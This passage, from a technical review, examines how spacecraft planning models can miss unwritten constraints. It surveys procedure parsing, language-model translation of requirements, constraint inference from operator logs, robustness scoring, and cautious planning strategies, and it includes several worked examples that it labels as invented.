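Incidents, like anomaly reports, are a poor guide to limits that everyone has always respected. Nobody seems to have published a count of the constraints that critical-incident interviews have added to a spacecraft model. The closest evidence is from the surgeons described earlier, who recalled more steps after prompting but still left many out.

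### From procedure text to a planner model

When a constraint is already in a document, software can do much of the encoding. Orbital Express, a 2007 mission by the US defense research agency DARPA, tested refueling and repair in orbit with two spacecraft. Its procedures could change within hours of the deadline for the next day's plan, too late for anyone to remodel them by hand. Knight, Chouinard and colleagues wrote a program to turn the procedures into ASPEN models, which they describe in *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness* (2014).

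Operators wrote each procedure as a table in Microsoft Word. Every row gave a step's number, the person responsible, the action, the expected response and the duration. The planners copied the table into Excel, where a simple parser looked for commands, loops and "if" statements and worked out how each step affected memory, power and communications. The wording was almost as strict as a programming language, so the parser did not have to handle unrestricted English. Space station procedures leave more to a trained reader's interpretation.

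When a command needed a value that the table did not supply, the program inserted the name of a variable that did not exist, so the model would not run until someone had decided where the value should come from. ASPEN also rejected badly formed commands, which led the team to correct many procedures. These checks were a good safeguard against gaps that the parser could detect, but if a procedure had left out a cooling period, there would have been no gap in the table.

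Chouinard, Knight and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in *An ASPEN Application*. Modelers sometimes had to manually add choices that the procedure table did not show, and a generated model could not capture a procedure's full intent if the table didn't express it.

The flight director estimated that using ASPEN shortened the mission by 26 percent, halved the daily planning staff and cut planning errors by 35 percent. Knight and colleagues put the savings at $10.4 million, for a planning system that cost less than $1 million. They also report that the team never sent a misconfigured command. These estimates cover the whole planning system and have no comparison mission, so they do not show how much the model generator contributed. They support the view that quick encoding is valuable, but provide little evidence about unwritten constraints.

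### What language models extract from text

Language models can work with much looser text than the Orbital Express parser could. *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the existing mathematical description of a spacecraft rendezvous, the matching code and a new requirement in plain English. The model writes the requirement as a formula and then as code, which engineers otherwise do by hand when they encode a flight rule. A conventional solver then computes the trajectory. The test was a preliminary case study.

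Translating a rule into formal logic can fail even when the rule is written down. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and had language models translate them into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The models identified individual facts well but had trouble combining them, especially when the timing was implicit. In one requirement about navigation units, they treated "unless" as a simple "not" when it meant "until". Suppose a rule tells a spacecraft to use unit A unless it fails. If "unless" means "not", the spacecraft must return to unit A whenever the fault clears, but if it means "until", nothing requires it to return.

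Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes, but how researchers test them matters as much as the score. *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025) uses 100 tasks for each of three kinds of puzzle: stacking blocks, delivering packages and mixing drinks. It measures *syntactic accuracy*, the share of tasks for which the planning software finds no syntax errors in the generated planning model, and *semantic accuracy*, the share for which the software finds a correct plan. A language model can score perfectly on syntactic accuracy while leaving a safety rule out of the planning model it generates.

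*PDDLCoder* (2026) is closer to a spacecraft modeler's problem. Its benchmark describes 23 planning domains in plain language and deliberately leaves out some formal details. It scores a generated model by executing the model's plans in a simulated world that follows the correct rules. The study does not claim that a model that passes is equivalent to the correct one, since a model could lack a rule and still pass if none of the test plans broke that rule.

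Benchmark text also tends to be more helpful than mission documents. The descriptions in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) cover every action, in some cases with its preconditions and effects. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), earlier research found that performance drops substantially when the text is less formulaic. Flight rules, emails and anomaly reports are probably even harder.

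### What better reading cannot recover

Even perfect translation would close only the encoding gap. Let T be the set of constraints that documents state, and C* the set that safety requires, as before. A perfect reader would put every real constraint in T into the planning model, and the model would still lack

> C* \ T

which is every required constraint that no document states. Unwritten constraints belong to this remainder by definition.

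Asking for clarification doesn't entirely solve this. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) instructs a language model to ask questions about an ambiguous description before it extracts any constraints. But the instruction to go out of the airlock and attach a tether is not ambiguous, and nothing in its wording suggests that all the tethers might be in use.

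A capable language model could still infer constraints that no document states. If one document gave an instrument's heating rate, another its cooling rate and a third its damage threshold, the model could calculate how long the instrument must stay off between sessions. It could also suggest constraints from general engineering knowledge, such as keeping a camera's cover closed near the Sun. An engineer would have to confirm these suggestions, since they might not apply to that particular spacecraft. Neither method would recover a fact that nobody had recorded, such as a particular valve's tendency to stick after a long cold period.

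*OrbitTAMP* (2026) is designed to plan spacecraft rendezvous from incomplete, spoken-style commands. According to its description, a mission command usually states only part of what a planner needs, and the rest requires expertise in mission design. A language model interprets the command, and separate planning modules fill in the missing timing and waypoints within limits that engineers still have to supply.

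### Inferring constraints from past commands

Command logs can contain evidence of a constraint that nobody has stated. If operators keep avoiding something that would have helped them reach their goal, such a constraint may be the reason. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm.

They assume that people usually choose actions with a high reward, but not always. Let ξ be a possible sequence of actions, R(ξ) its reward and C a set of constraints. In a system whose actions have predictable results, the probability that someone chooses ξ is

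> P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 if it does not

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the sequences that obey C. Forbidding a sequence makes Z smaller, which makes each remaining sequence more probable. The constraints that best explain a log are therefore those that forbid the sequences people would otherwise have been most likely to choose, without forbidding anything they actually did:

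> Ĉ = the C that maximizes P₀(F(C)), provided that F(C) contains no logged sequence

Here F(C) is the set of sequences that C forbids, and P₀ is their probability with no added constraints.

Without further limits, the constraints that best fit the log forbid everything that is not in it. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time. They choose the one that most improves the fit, recalculate, and stop when the next would improve it by less than a chosen threshold.

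In a simulated grid, their algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it had been allowed, because the goal was to the right. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the algorithm detected the obstacle but wrongly marked three clear squares as forbidden.

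### A worked example

The following log is invented. An orbiter turns towards Earth before each ground contact, and its operators can then send data in four ways. The score is the value of the data minus a penalty for the power and staff time used.

| How the operators send data | Score | Expected share if nothing is forbidden | Times used in 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rate, immediately after the turn | 3 | 70.2% | 0 |
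| High rate, five minutes after the turn | 2 | 25.8% | 18 |
| Low rate, five minutes after the turn | 0 | 3.5% | 2 |
| Backup antenna, five minutes after the turn | −2 | 0.5% | 0 |

The operators never transmitted within five minutes of a turn, although transmitting immediately would have been the most attractive choice. If they had been free to do so, the chance that they would never do it in 20 contacts would be about 3 in 100 billion. The log also contains no use of the backup antenna, but there was a 91 percent chance of that even without a rule against it.

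The algorithm measures how much each rule improves the average log-likelihood of a contact. The five-minute rule improves it by 1.21, and adding a ban on the backup antenna would improve it by only 0.016 more. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the algorithm would accept the first rule and reject the second. It couldn't propose a ban on the low rate, because the operators used that rate twice.

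The figure of 3 in 100 billion is much too low, though, because the calculation treats every contact as a separate decision. Operators often reuse a sequence that has worked. If they wrote one script for the high rate and one for the low rate, and copied them from then on, the log records only two decisions. The chance that both scripts would include the wait by coincidence is then about 9 percent.

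The method has other weaknesses when applied to real logs. A single emergency contact immediately after a turn would rule out the constraint, since Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to obey it. The log must also record what the constraint depends on, here the time since the last turn. The method also assumes that people mostly pursue the highest reward, which is doubtful for spacecraft operators because they build in margins. An algorithm could mistake the padding in the rovers' old schedules for a rule about how long activities must last.

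### More recent methods

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's method, and later work has addressed some of its limitations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version of the formula with a penalty for each added constraint, which makes the algorithm less likely to forbid too much.

Another approach resembles the comparison that Earth Observing One's modelers made by hand between planned and flown sequences. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that computes its own behavior for a task and then looks for the constraint c that best separates it from the expert's:

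> ĉ = the c that maximizes J(learned behavior, c) − J(expert behavior, c)

J measures how strongly each behavior conflicts with c. The procedure then computes new behavior that respects the constraint and repeats the comparison.

Some methods learn by trying actions that may break the unknown constraint, which would be unacceptable on a spacecraft. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its algorithm learns from them how the system moves, then generates similar behavior that would have earned a higher reward and treats the fact that it wasn't used as a sign of where the constraint lies. In simulated robot tasks, the algorithm learned safer constraints than earlier methods that also avoided live experiments. But it assumes that each demonstration was the best available choice,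 at least compared with small changes to it, so a five-minute wait that operators kept out of habit would look like a constraint here too.

People also have different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) sorts demonstrations into groups with different goals and looks for constraints that all the groups share. In the test grid, one simulated expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. Over 50 runs, the algorithm found about 96 percent of the forbidden squares, and about 87 percent of the squares it marked as forbidden were forbidden. Most of the false alarms shown in the paper were squares that no expert had visited. A version that assumed a single set of preferences did almost as well, so separating the groups contributed little to finding constraints in this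 test.

On a spacecraft, the groups could be different shifts. If one shift always waits five minutes after a turn and another never does, the wait is probably a habit, or else the shift that skips it is taking a risk. Either way, the modeler has a reason to ask about the wait.

None of these methods can find a limit that the operators never had a reason to break, such as the unwritten rule of an hour between Hyperion sessions in the earlier example.

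### Safety need, habit or leftover

Even a real regularity can have several causes. The operators of the invented orbiter might wait five minutes because:

- the turning motors and the transmitter together draw too much current
- the first operator liked to check the pointing by hand, and everyone copied the script
- the original transmitter needed time to warm up, but the orbiter switched to its backup years ago

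All three explanations predict the same log. In terms of probability,

> P(safety need | log) / P(habit | log) = P(safety need) / P(habit)

so the log leaves their relative odds exactly where they were. Another thousand identical contacts would make the pattern more certain without making any of the explanations more likely than the others.

Other records may help explain the wait. If it first appeared the week after a power fault, it is more likely to be needed for safety. If it began with the original transmitter and that transmitter's manual specifies a five-minute warm-up, the wait is probably a leftover. When the records don't contain an explanation, the modeler has to ask someone.

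An inferred rule gives the operator something specific to respond to. "Why do you always wait five minutes after a turn?" is much easier to answer than "What constraints do you follow?" The modeler should also ask which component the rule protects and when it began, because an operator may otherwise say that the wait is safer without knowing why. The answer then determines what happens to the rule:

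| Answer | What the modeler does |
|---|---|
| Safety need | Adds the constraint and records the reason |
| Habit | Leaves it out, or adds it as a preference |
| Leftover | Asks an engineer to confirm that the component is no longer in use, then leaves it out |
| Nobody knows | Keeps it provisionally and looks for evidence |

### What the questions cost

No published study seems to measure how long experts take to judge inferred rules, so the figures here are invented. If an algorithm proposes 200 rules and an operator spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes 50 hours. If 20 of those rules turn out to be safety needs, the operator has spent two and a half hours for each one found. Having a second operator answer separately would double the time, but it could expose a reason that one of them had only assumed.

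It would be worse for the modeler to keep all 200 rules or to discard them all. Keeping them may prevent the planner from doing much that the operators have not already done, which would defeat much of its purpose, while discarding them may lead to plans that break any of the 20 that matter.

The modeler can save time by first running the planner without the inferred rules and asking only about those that its plans break. If the plans break 40 of them, the first round of questions takes 10 hours. The modeler should keep the list, because the other 160 may matter when scientists request new kinds of observations or the team gives the planner more freedom.

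The reasons for rejecting a rule are also worth keeping. If the orbiter's backup transmitter fails and the team returns to the original, the five-minute warm-up applies again.

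## What can a planner do when its model is known to be incomplete?

Even after a team has questioned its operators and searched its logs, its planning model will probably lack some constraints. The planner's options depend on how much the modeler knows. The modeler may have a list of possible constraints. For example, the invented orbiter's five-minute wait after a turn could be on the list if nobody could explain it. The planner can then weigh these possibilities or ask about them. If the modeler has no idea what is missing, the planner can only be cautious in general, which means scheduling fewer observations.

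### Scoring a plan against every possible model

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let a modeler mark parts of a model as uncertain. Besides the preconditions that an action definitely needs, the modeler can list possible preconditions and possible effects, each with an estimated probability of being real. The default is one half. Since any combination of these items may be real, K of them produce 2^K complete models, or *completions*. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds:

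> R(π) = the sum of P(D) over every completion D in which π succeeds

Suppose the modeler of a hypothetical orbiter suspects its camera has three unstated preconditions. The camera may need ten minutes to warm up (probability 0.5), the antenna may have to be still (0.2), and the transmitter may have to be off (0.1). Plan 1 warms up the camera but takes the picture with the antenna moving and the transmitter on. Plan 2 also stops the antenna.

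| Preconditions that are real | Probability | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Warm-up | 0.36 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Antenna still | 0.09 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Transmitter off | 0.04 | Fails | Fails |
| Warm-up, antenna still | 0.09 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Warm-up, transmitter off | 0.04 | Fails | Fails |
| Antenna still, transmitter off | 0.01 | Fails | Fails |
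| All three | 0.01 | Fails | Fails |

Plan 1 has a robustness of 0.72, and plan 2 has a robustness of 0.90. If the modeler had left every probability at one half, these scores would be 0.25 and 0.50, so the scores depend heavily on the modeler's guesses.

The probabilities describe what the modeler doesn't know, not random behavior in the camera. If the transmitter interferes with the camera, it will do so every time. If an operator uses plan 2 for 100 pictures, there is therefore a 90 percent chance that all of them will be fine and a 10 percent chance that none will, rather than a likely loss of about ten.

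A plan's robustness score also depends on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues count a plan as successful if it reaches its goal, and they assume that an action does nothing if its preconditions aren't met. In their example, a second action may achieve the goal if the first one fails, which gives the plan a robustness of 0.75. If any failed action counted as a failure of the plan, the score would be 0.50. On a spacecraft, an action taken in the wrong conditions may break something, so the stricter definition is safer.

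### What the scores cost to compute

Nguyen and colleagues translated their problem into a form that an existing planner could solve. One test involved two imaginary satellites with instruments whose lenses might spoil the pictures, depending on the material. With three materials, a plan with a robustness of 0.5 had 37 actions and took about 26 seconds to compute. A plan with a robustness of 0.6 had 53 actions and took 217 seconds. With five materials, the planner could not find a plan with a robustness of 0.7 within the 15 minutes allowed for each plan, although one existed. That problem had only 32 completions, while a model with 20 uncertain constraints would have more than a million.

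The extra actions in these plans mostly prepared backup instruments. Backups improve the chance of getting a picture, but they don't protect the hardware.

No efficient way to compute robustness exactly is known, so Nguyen (2014), in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, estimates it with upper and lower bounds during the search. The resulting planner, PISA, produced better plans in less time than DeFault, an earlier planner from *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* that counts the versions of the model in which a plan would fail.

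Nguyen and colleagues name NASA's mission planning as a field where detailed, complete models are necessary and feasible, so they did not have spacecraft in mind. The corrections that Earth Observing One's team made in flight suggest that this view was too optimistic. Robustness scores could help a mission that has inferred rules nobody can explain. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) goes further by generating the candidate models from example plans before it searches for the plan most likely to work across them.

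### Asking before changing something

A planner can often find out whether a suspected constraint is real by asking someone who knows. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planner that classifies the features of its surroundings as free, locked or unknown. It treats every unknown feature as locked until a person gives permission to change it.

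In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and, in some cases, moving a box. The planner works out the best route for each combination of permissions and asks only about features that at least one of those routes would change. If it can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most by which a different question could have led to a better route. In 1,500 simulated grids of 36 squares, the method's questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it found them faster. But in the worst case, the computation doubles with each additional relevant feature.

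A planner that treated the camera's power as locked might have helped on Deep Space 1, where the team learned of the rule against switching the camera off only shortly before the experiment. The question of whether the planner could switch it off would have come up during development, and the engineers might have thought about the thermal effects sooner.

In the earlier invented example, the method would not find the unwritten requirement to wait an hour between Hyperion sessions, because the planner already has permission to switch the instrument on and off and so would not send a query. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the planner's model includes every effect of its actions and that the only uncertainty is about what the person will accept. If the model omits temperature, the planner can't request permission to heat the instrument.

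*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where a planner starts without a safe plan. The planner asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose one plan needs permissions A and B, another needs A and C, and the chance of getting permission is 50 percent for A and 60 percent each for B and C. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, while a planner that starts with B or C because they are more likely to be granted needs 2.24. With 14 unknown features, finding the best next question took about 41 seconds, but quicker approximations did almost as well.

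### Learning about side effects

Related research deals with *negative side effects*, the unwanted results of an action that accompany its intended ones. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its model ignores puddles. According to their survey, the available methods generally target effects that are significant but not safety-critical, and researchers have tested them on toy problems.

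In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) had software learn a penalty for side effects from feedback. The software then replanned to avoid the side effects, and could give up some performance on its main task to do so, up to a limit called the slack. In simulated driving and box-pushing, some kinds of feedback reduced the penalties substantially after 500 samples. The software did much worse when its description of the world omitted a relevant feature, such as whether the box was on a rug.

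This method puts the task first, so a spacecraft that used it might damage its camera if avoiding the damage would exceed the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude catastrophic effects for this reason. Engineers would have to put safety first and collect most of the feedback in simulation.

Questions also take up people's time. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that chooses where to ask and what kind of answer to request, such as a simple approval or a correction, while accounting for the effort each requires. The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, neither of which is certain in spaceflight. A distant spacecraft has to wait for its next contact, and the space station's controllers in December 2013 would have given a confident but wrong answer about the heat exchanger that nearly froze.

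### Recent work on knowing what to ask

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies features its demonstrations covered poorly and requests more demonstrations of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of movements for a person to compare. On Earth Observing One, such software might detect that the log contained no short gaps between Hyperion sessions and ask an operator whether a three-minute gap was acceptable. The answer could reveal the unwritten requirement for an hour between sessions, but only if the software treated the length of the gap as a feature.

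*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a fixed share of tasks is ambiguous, software that never asks before acting will make errors in proportion to the number of tasks. With k well-chosen questions, each with m possible answers, the chance of error on an ambiguous task falls to at most 1 in m^k, or 1 in 32 for five yes-or-no questions. But the software has to recognize that a task is ambiguous, and a request for two pictures three minutes apart seems clear.

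Other systems learn by acting. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that guesses what its model lacks, plans with those guesses and tests them. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports trials of another learning method on six benchmark problems and two tasks with a real robot arm. A failed action is usually tolerable for a robot arm, but it might destroy a spacecraft or cause damage that nobody notices.

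Experimenting in a simulator is safer. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that generates many simulated situations and runs both the software under test and an independent planner in them. If only the independent planner can complete a task safely, the tested software has an error. AIProbe detected more errors than earlier methods in five test domains. Someone still has to specify which states are unsafe, so AIProbe would find heat damage only if the simulator calculated temperature and treated overheating as a failure.

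### Staying close to what has already flown

If nobody can list the possible constraints, the planner can stay close to what has worked before. Safe action model learning does this automatically. It treats every condition as necessary for an action unless the record shows the action succeeding without it. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) explains that a model can be consistent with past plans and still be unsafe, because a model in which no action has any preconditions would be consistent with all of them.

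With this approach, if the log recorded the gaps between Hyperion sessions and none was shorter than an hour, the learned model would require an hour between sessions, even if nobody had written that rule down or knew the reason for it. The model would also treat every harmless habit in the log as a requirement.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) notes that such a model will often reject plans that would have worked, and *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) notes that the planner may find no plan at all. The problem is worse when the record is short. One method in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) uses an action only if it has more independent examples than there are quantities involved, although an improved version can use an action after a single example.

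Earth Observing One gives a rough idea of how much is lost by restricting a planner to past practice. Keeping to the satellite's old pattern of one or two images in a row would have excluded about 40 percent of the images that the upgraded scheduler fitted into its test weeks.

Familiar commands can also become dangerous when the spacecraft changes. The loss of Mars Global Surveyor began with a routine solar-panel movement, made after an earlier error had disabled the panel limits.

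*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes a way to move beyond precedent gradually. The software starts with a set of actions known to be safe and a measure of how similar other actions are to them. It tries a new action only when it can infer from this similarity that the action is safe. The method is proven to stay safe with high probability, but someone has to supply a good measure of similarity. A poor one might treat taking four images in a row as much like taking two, although four heat the instrument more.

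### Wider margins and authority in stages

A margin can protect against a constraint that nobody has identified. In the earlier Hyperion example, two 18-minute sessions three minutes apart took the instrument past its damage threshold of 25 degrees above resting. If the team had cut each session to 12 minutes out of general caution, the peak would have been 23.1 degrees above resting. This would have reduced the observing time in each session by a third, and a third session after another three-minute gap would still have passed the threshold, reaching 34.2 degrees.

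Real missions also lose time to margins. JPL (2025) reports that Curiosity sat idle because operators had overestimated how long preheating would take. Perseverance's onboard planner was meant to recover some of this kind of lost time, so wide margins would defeat part of its purpose.

Another option is to give the planner more authority in stages, though this can delay its benefits. JPL began developing Perseverance's planner in 2016, started its test campaign in October 2021 and first used it on Mars two years later. The rover had landed in February 2021, so it ran on fixed schedules for more than two and a half years. Only part of that delay was due to deliberate caution.

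A team could extend the planner's authority after a certain number of plans without trouble, but it would need about 3,000 independent plans without a violation to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 breaks a missing constraint. At Perseverance's rate of roughly 400 plans in 26 months, that would take 16 years. Extending authority in stages is more useful for limiting how much is new at each step. Perseverance's team allowed changes in timing before it allowed reordering, and Earth Observing One's engineers tried out runs of four images before scheduling them.

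### Reversible actions first

A planner can also postpone actions that it can't undo. A Mars rover, for example, could use its camera before drilling into a rock, since it can switch the camera off again but can't reverse the drilling. Doing the reversible work first gives people time to notice a problem. The mission loses little science if the drilling can wait, but it may lose the sample if the rover has to drive on that afternoon.

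The planner has to use its own incomplete model to judge which actions are reversible. SOHO's operators could normally spin Gyro A up again, but one sequence had disabled the function that spun it up in an emergency. Switching on an instrument can also be undone, but the heat damage it causes may be permanent. Researchers have expressed caution about irreversible actions as a penalty for making other states unreachable, but Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that one such method is hard to apply beyond simple grid worlds.

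### When stopping is unsafe

A spacecraft that detects trouble can usually stop its planned work, turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions. It misses its planned observations until operators understand what happened. This response doesn't require anyone to know which constraint is missing, but something has to trigger it. In the Hyperion example, only a temperature monitor would do so.

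The design of a safe state can also omit a constraint. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency attitude overheated a battery, and SOHO's emergency mode relied on a stopped gyroscope.

Sometimes stopping is more dangerous than continuing. A spacecraft arriving at Mars has to fire its engine within a short period to enter orbit, and if it waits for advice it will fly past the planet. A lander can't pause halfway down. Apollo's rule on lost telemetry changed from "abort" to "continue" as the lander neared the surface. A planner needs a similar rule for each time-critical maneuver, giving the last moment at which stopping is still safer than continuing. Alternatively, the mission can use a fixed, rehearsed sequence that the planner can't change until the maneuver is over. The mission should lose little science this way because such maneuvers are short.

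Stopping is probably an option most of the time, since most of the anomalies in Lutz and Mikulski's study happened outside such phases.

### What has been tried on spacecraft

The methods that missions have used in flight are mostly the simpler ones:

| Method | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Scoring plans over completions | Benchmark problems, including a toy satellite |
| Asking before changing unknown features | Small simulated grids |
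| Learning side effects from feedback | Simulated driving and box-pushing |
| Learning safe actions from past plans | Benchmark problems |
| Penalizing irreversible changes | Mostly grid worlds |
| Reusing flown sequences | Routine spacecraft operations |
| Adding margins | Curiosity and Perseverance |
| Extending authority in stages | Earth Observing One and Perseverance |
| Stopping in a safe state | Most spacecraft, through fault protection |

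Missions haven't measured how often margins or staged authority prevent a violation of an unknown constraint, and the algorithms haven't been tested on a realistic spacecraft model. Researchers could test both without risking a spacecraft. They could take the planning model of a retired satellite, delete some of its known constraints and give each method the same observation requests. They could then check the resulting plans against the full model and count how many unsafe plans each method allowed and how many observations it gave up.
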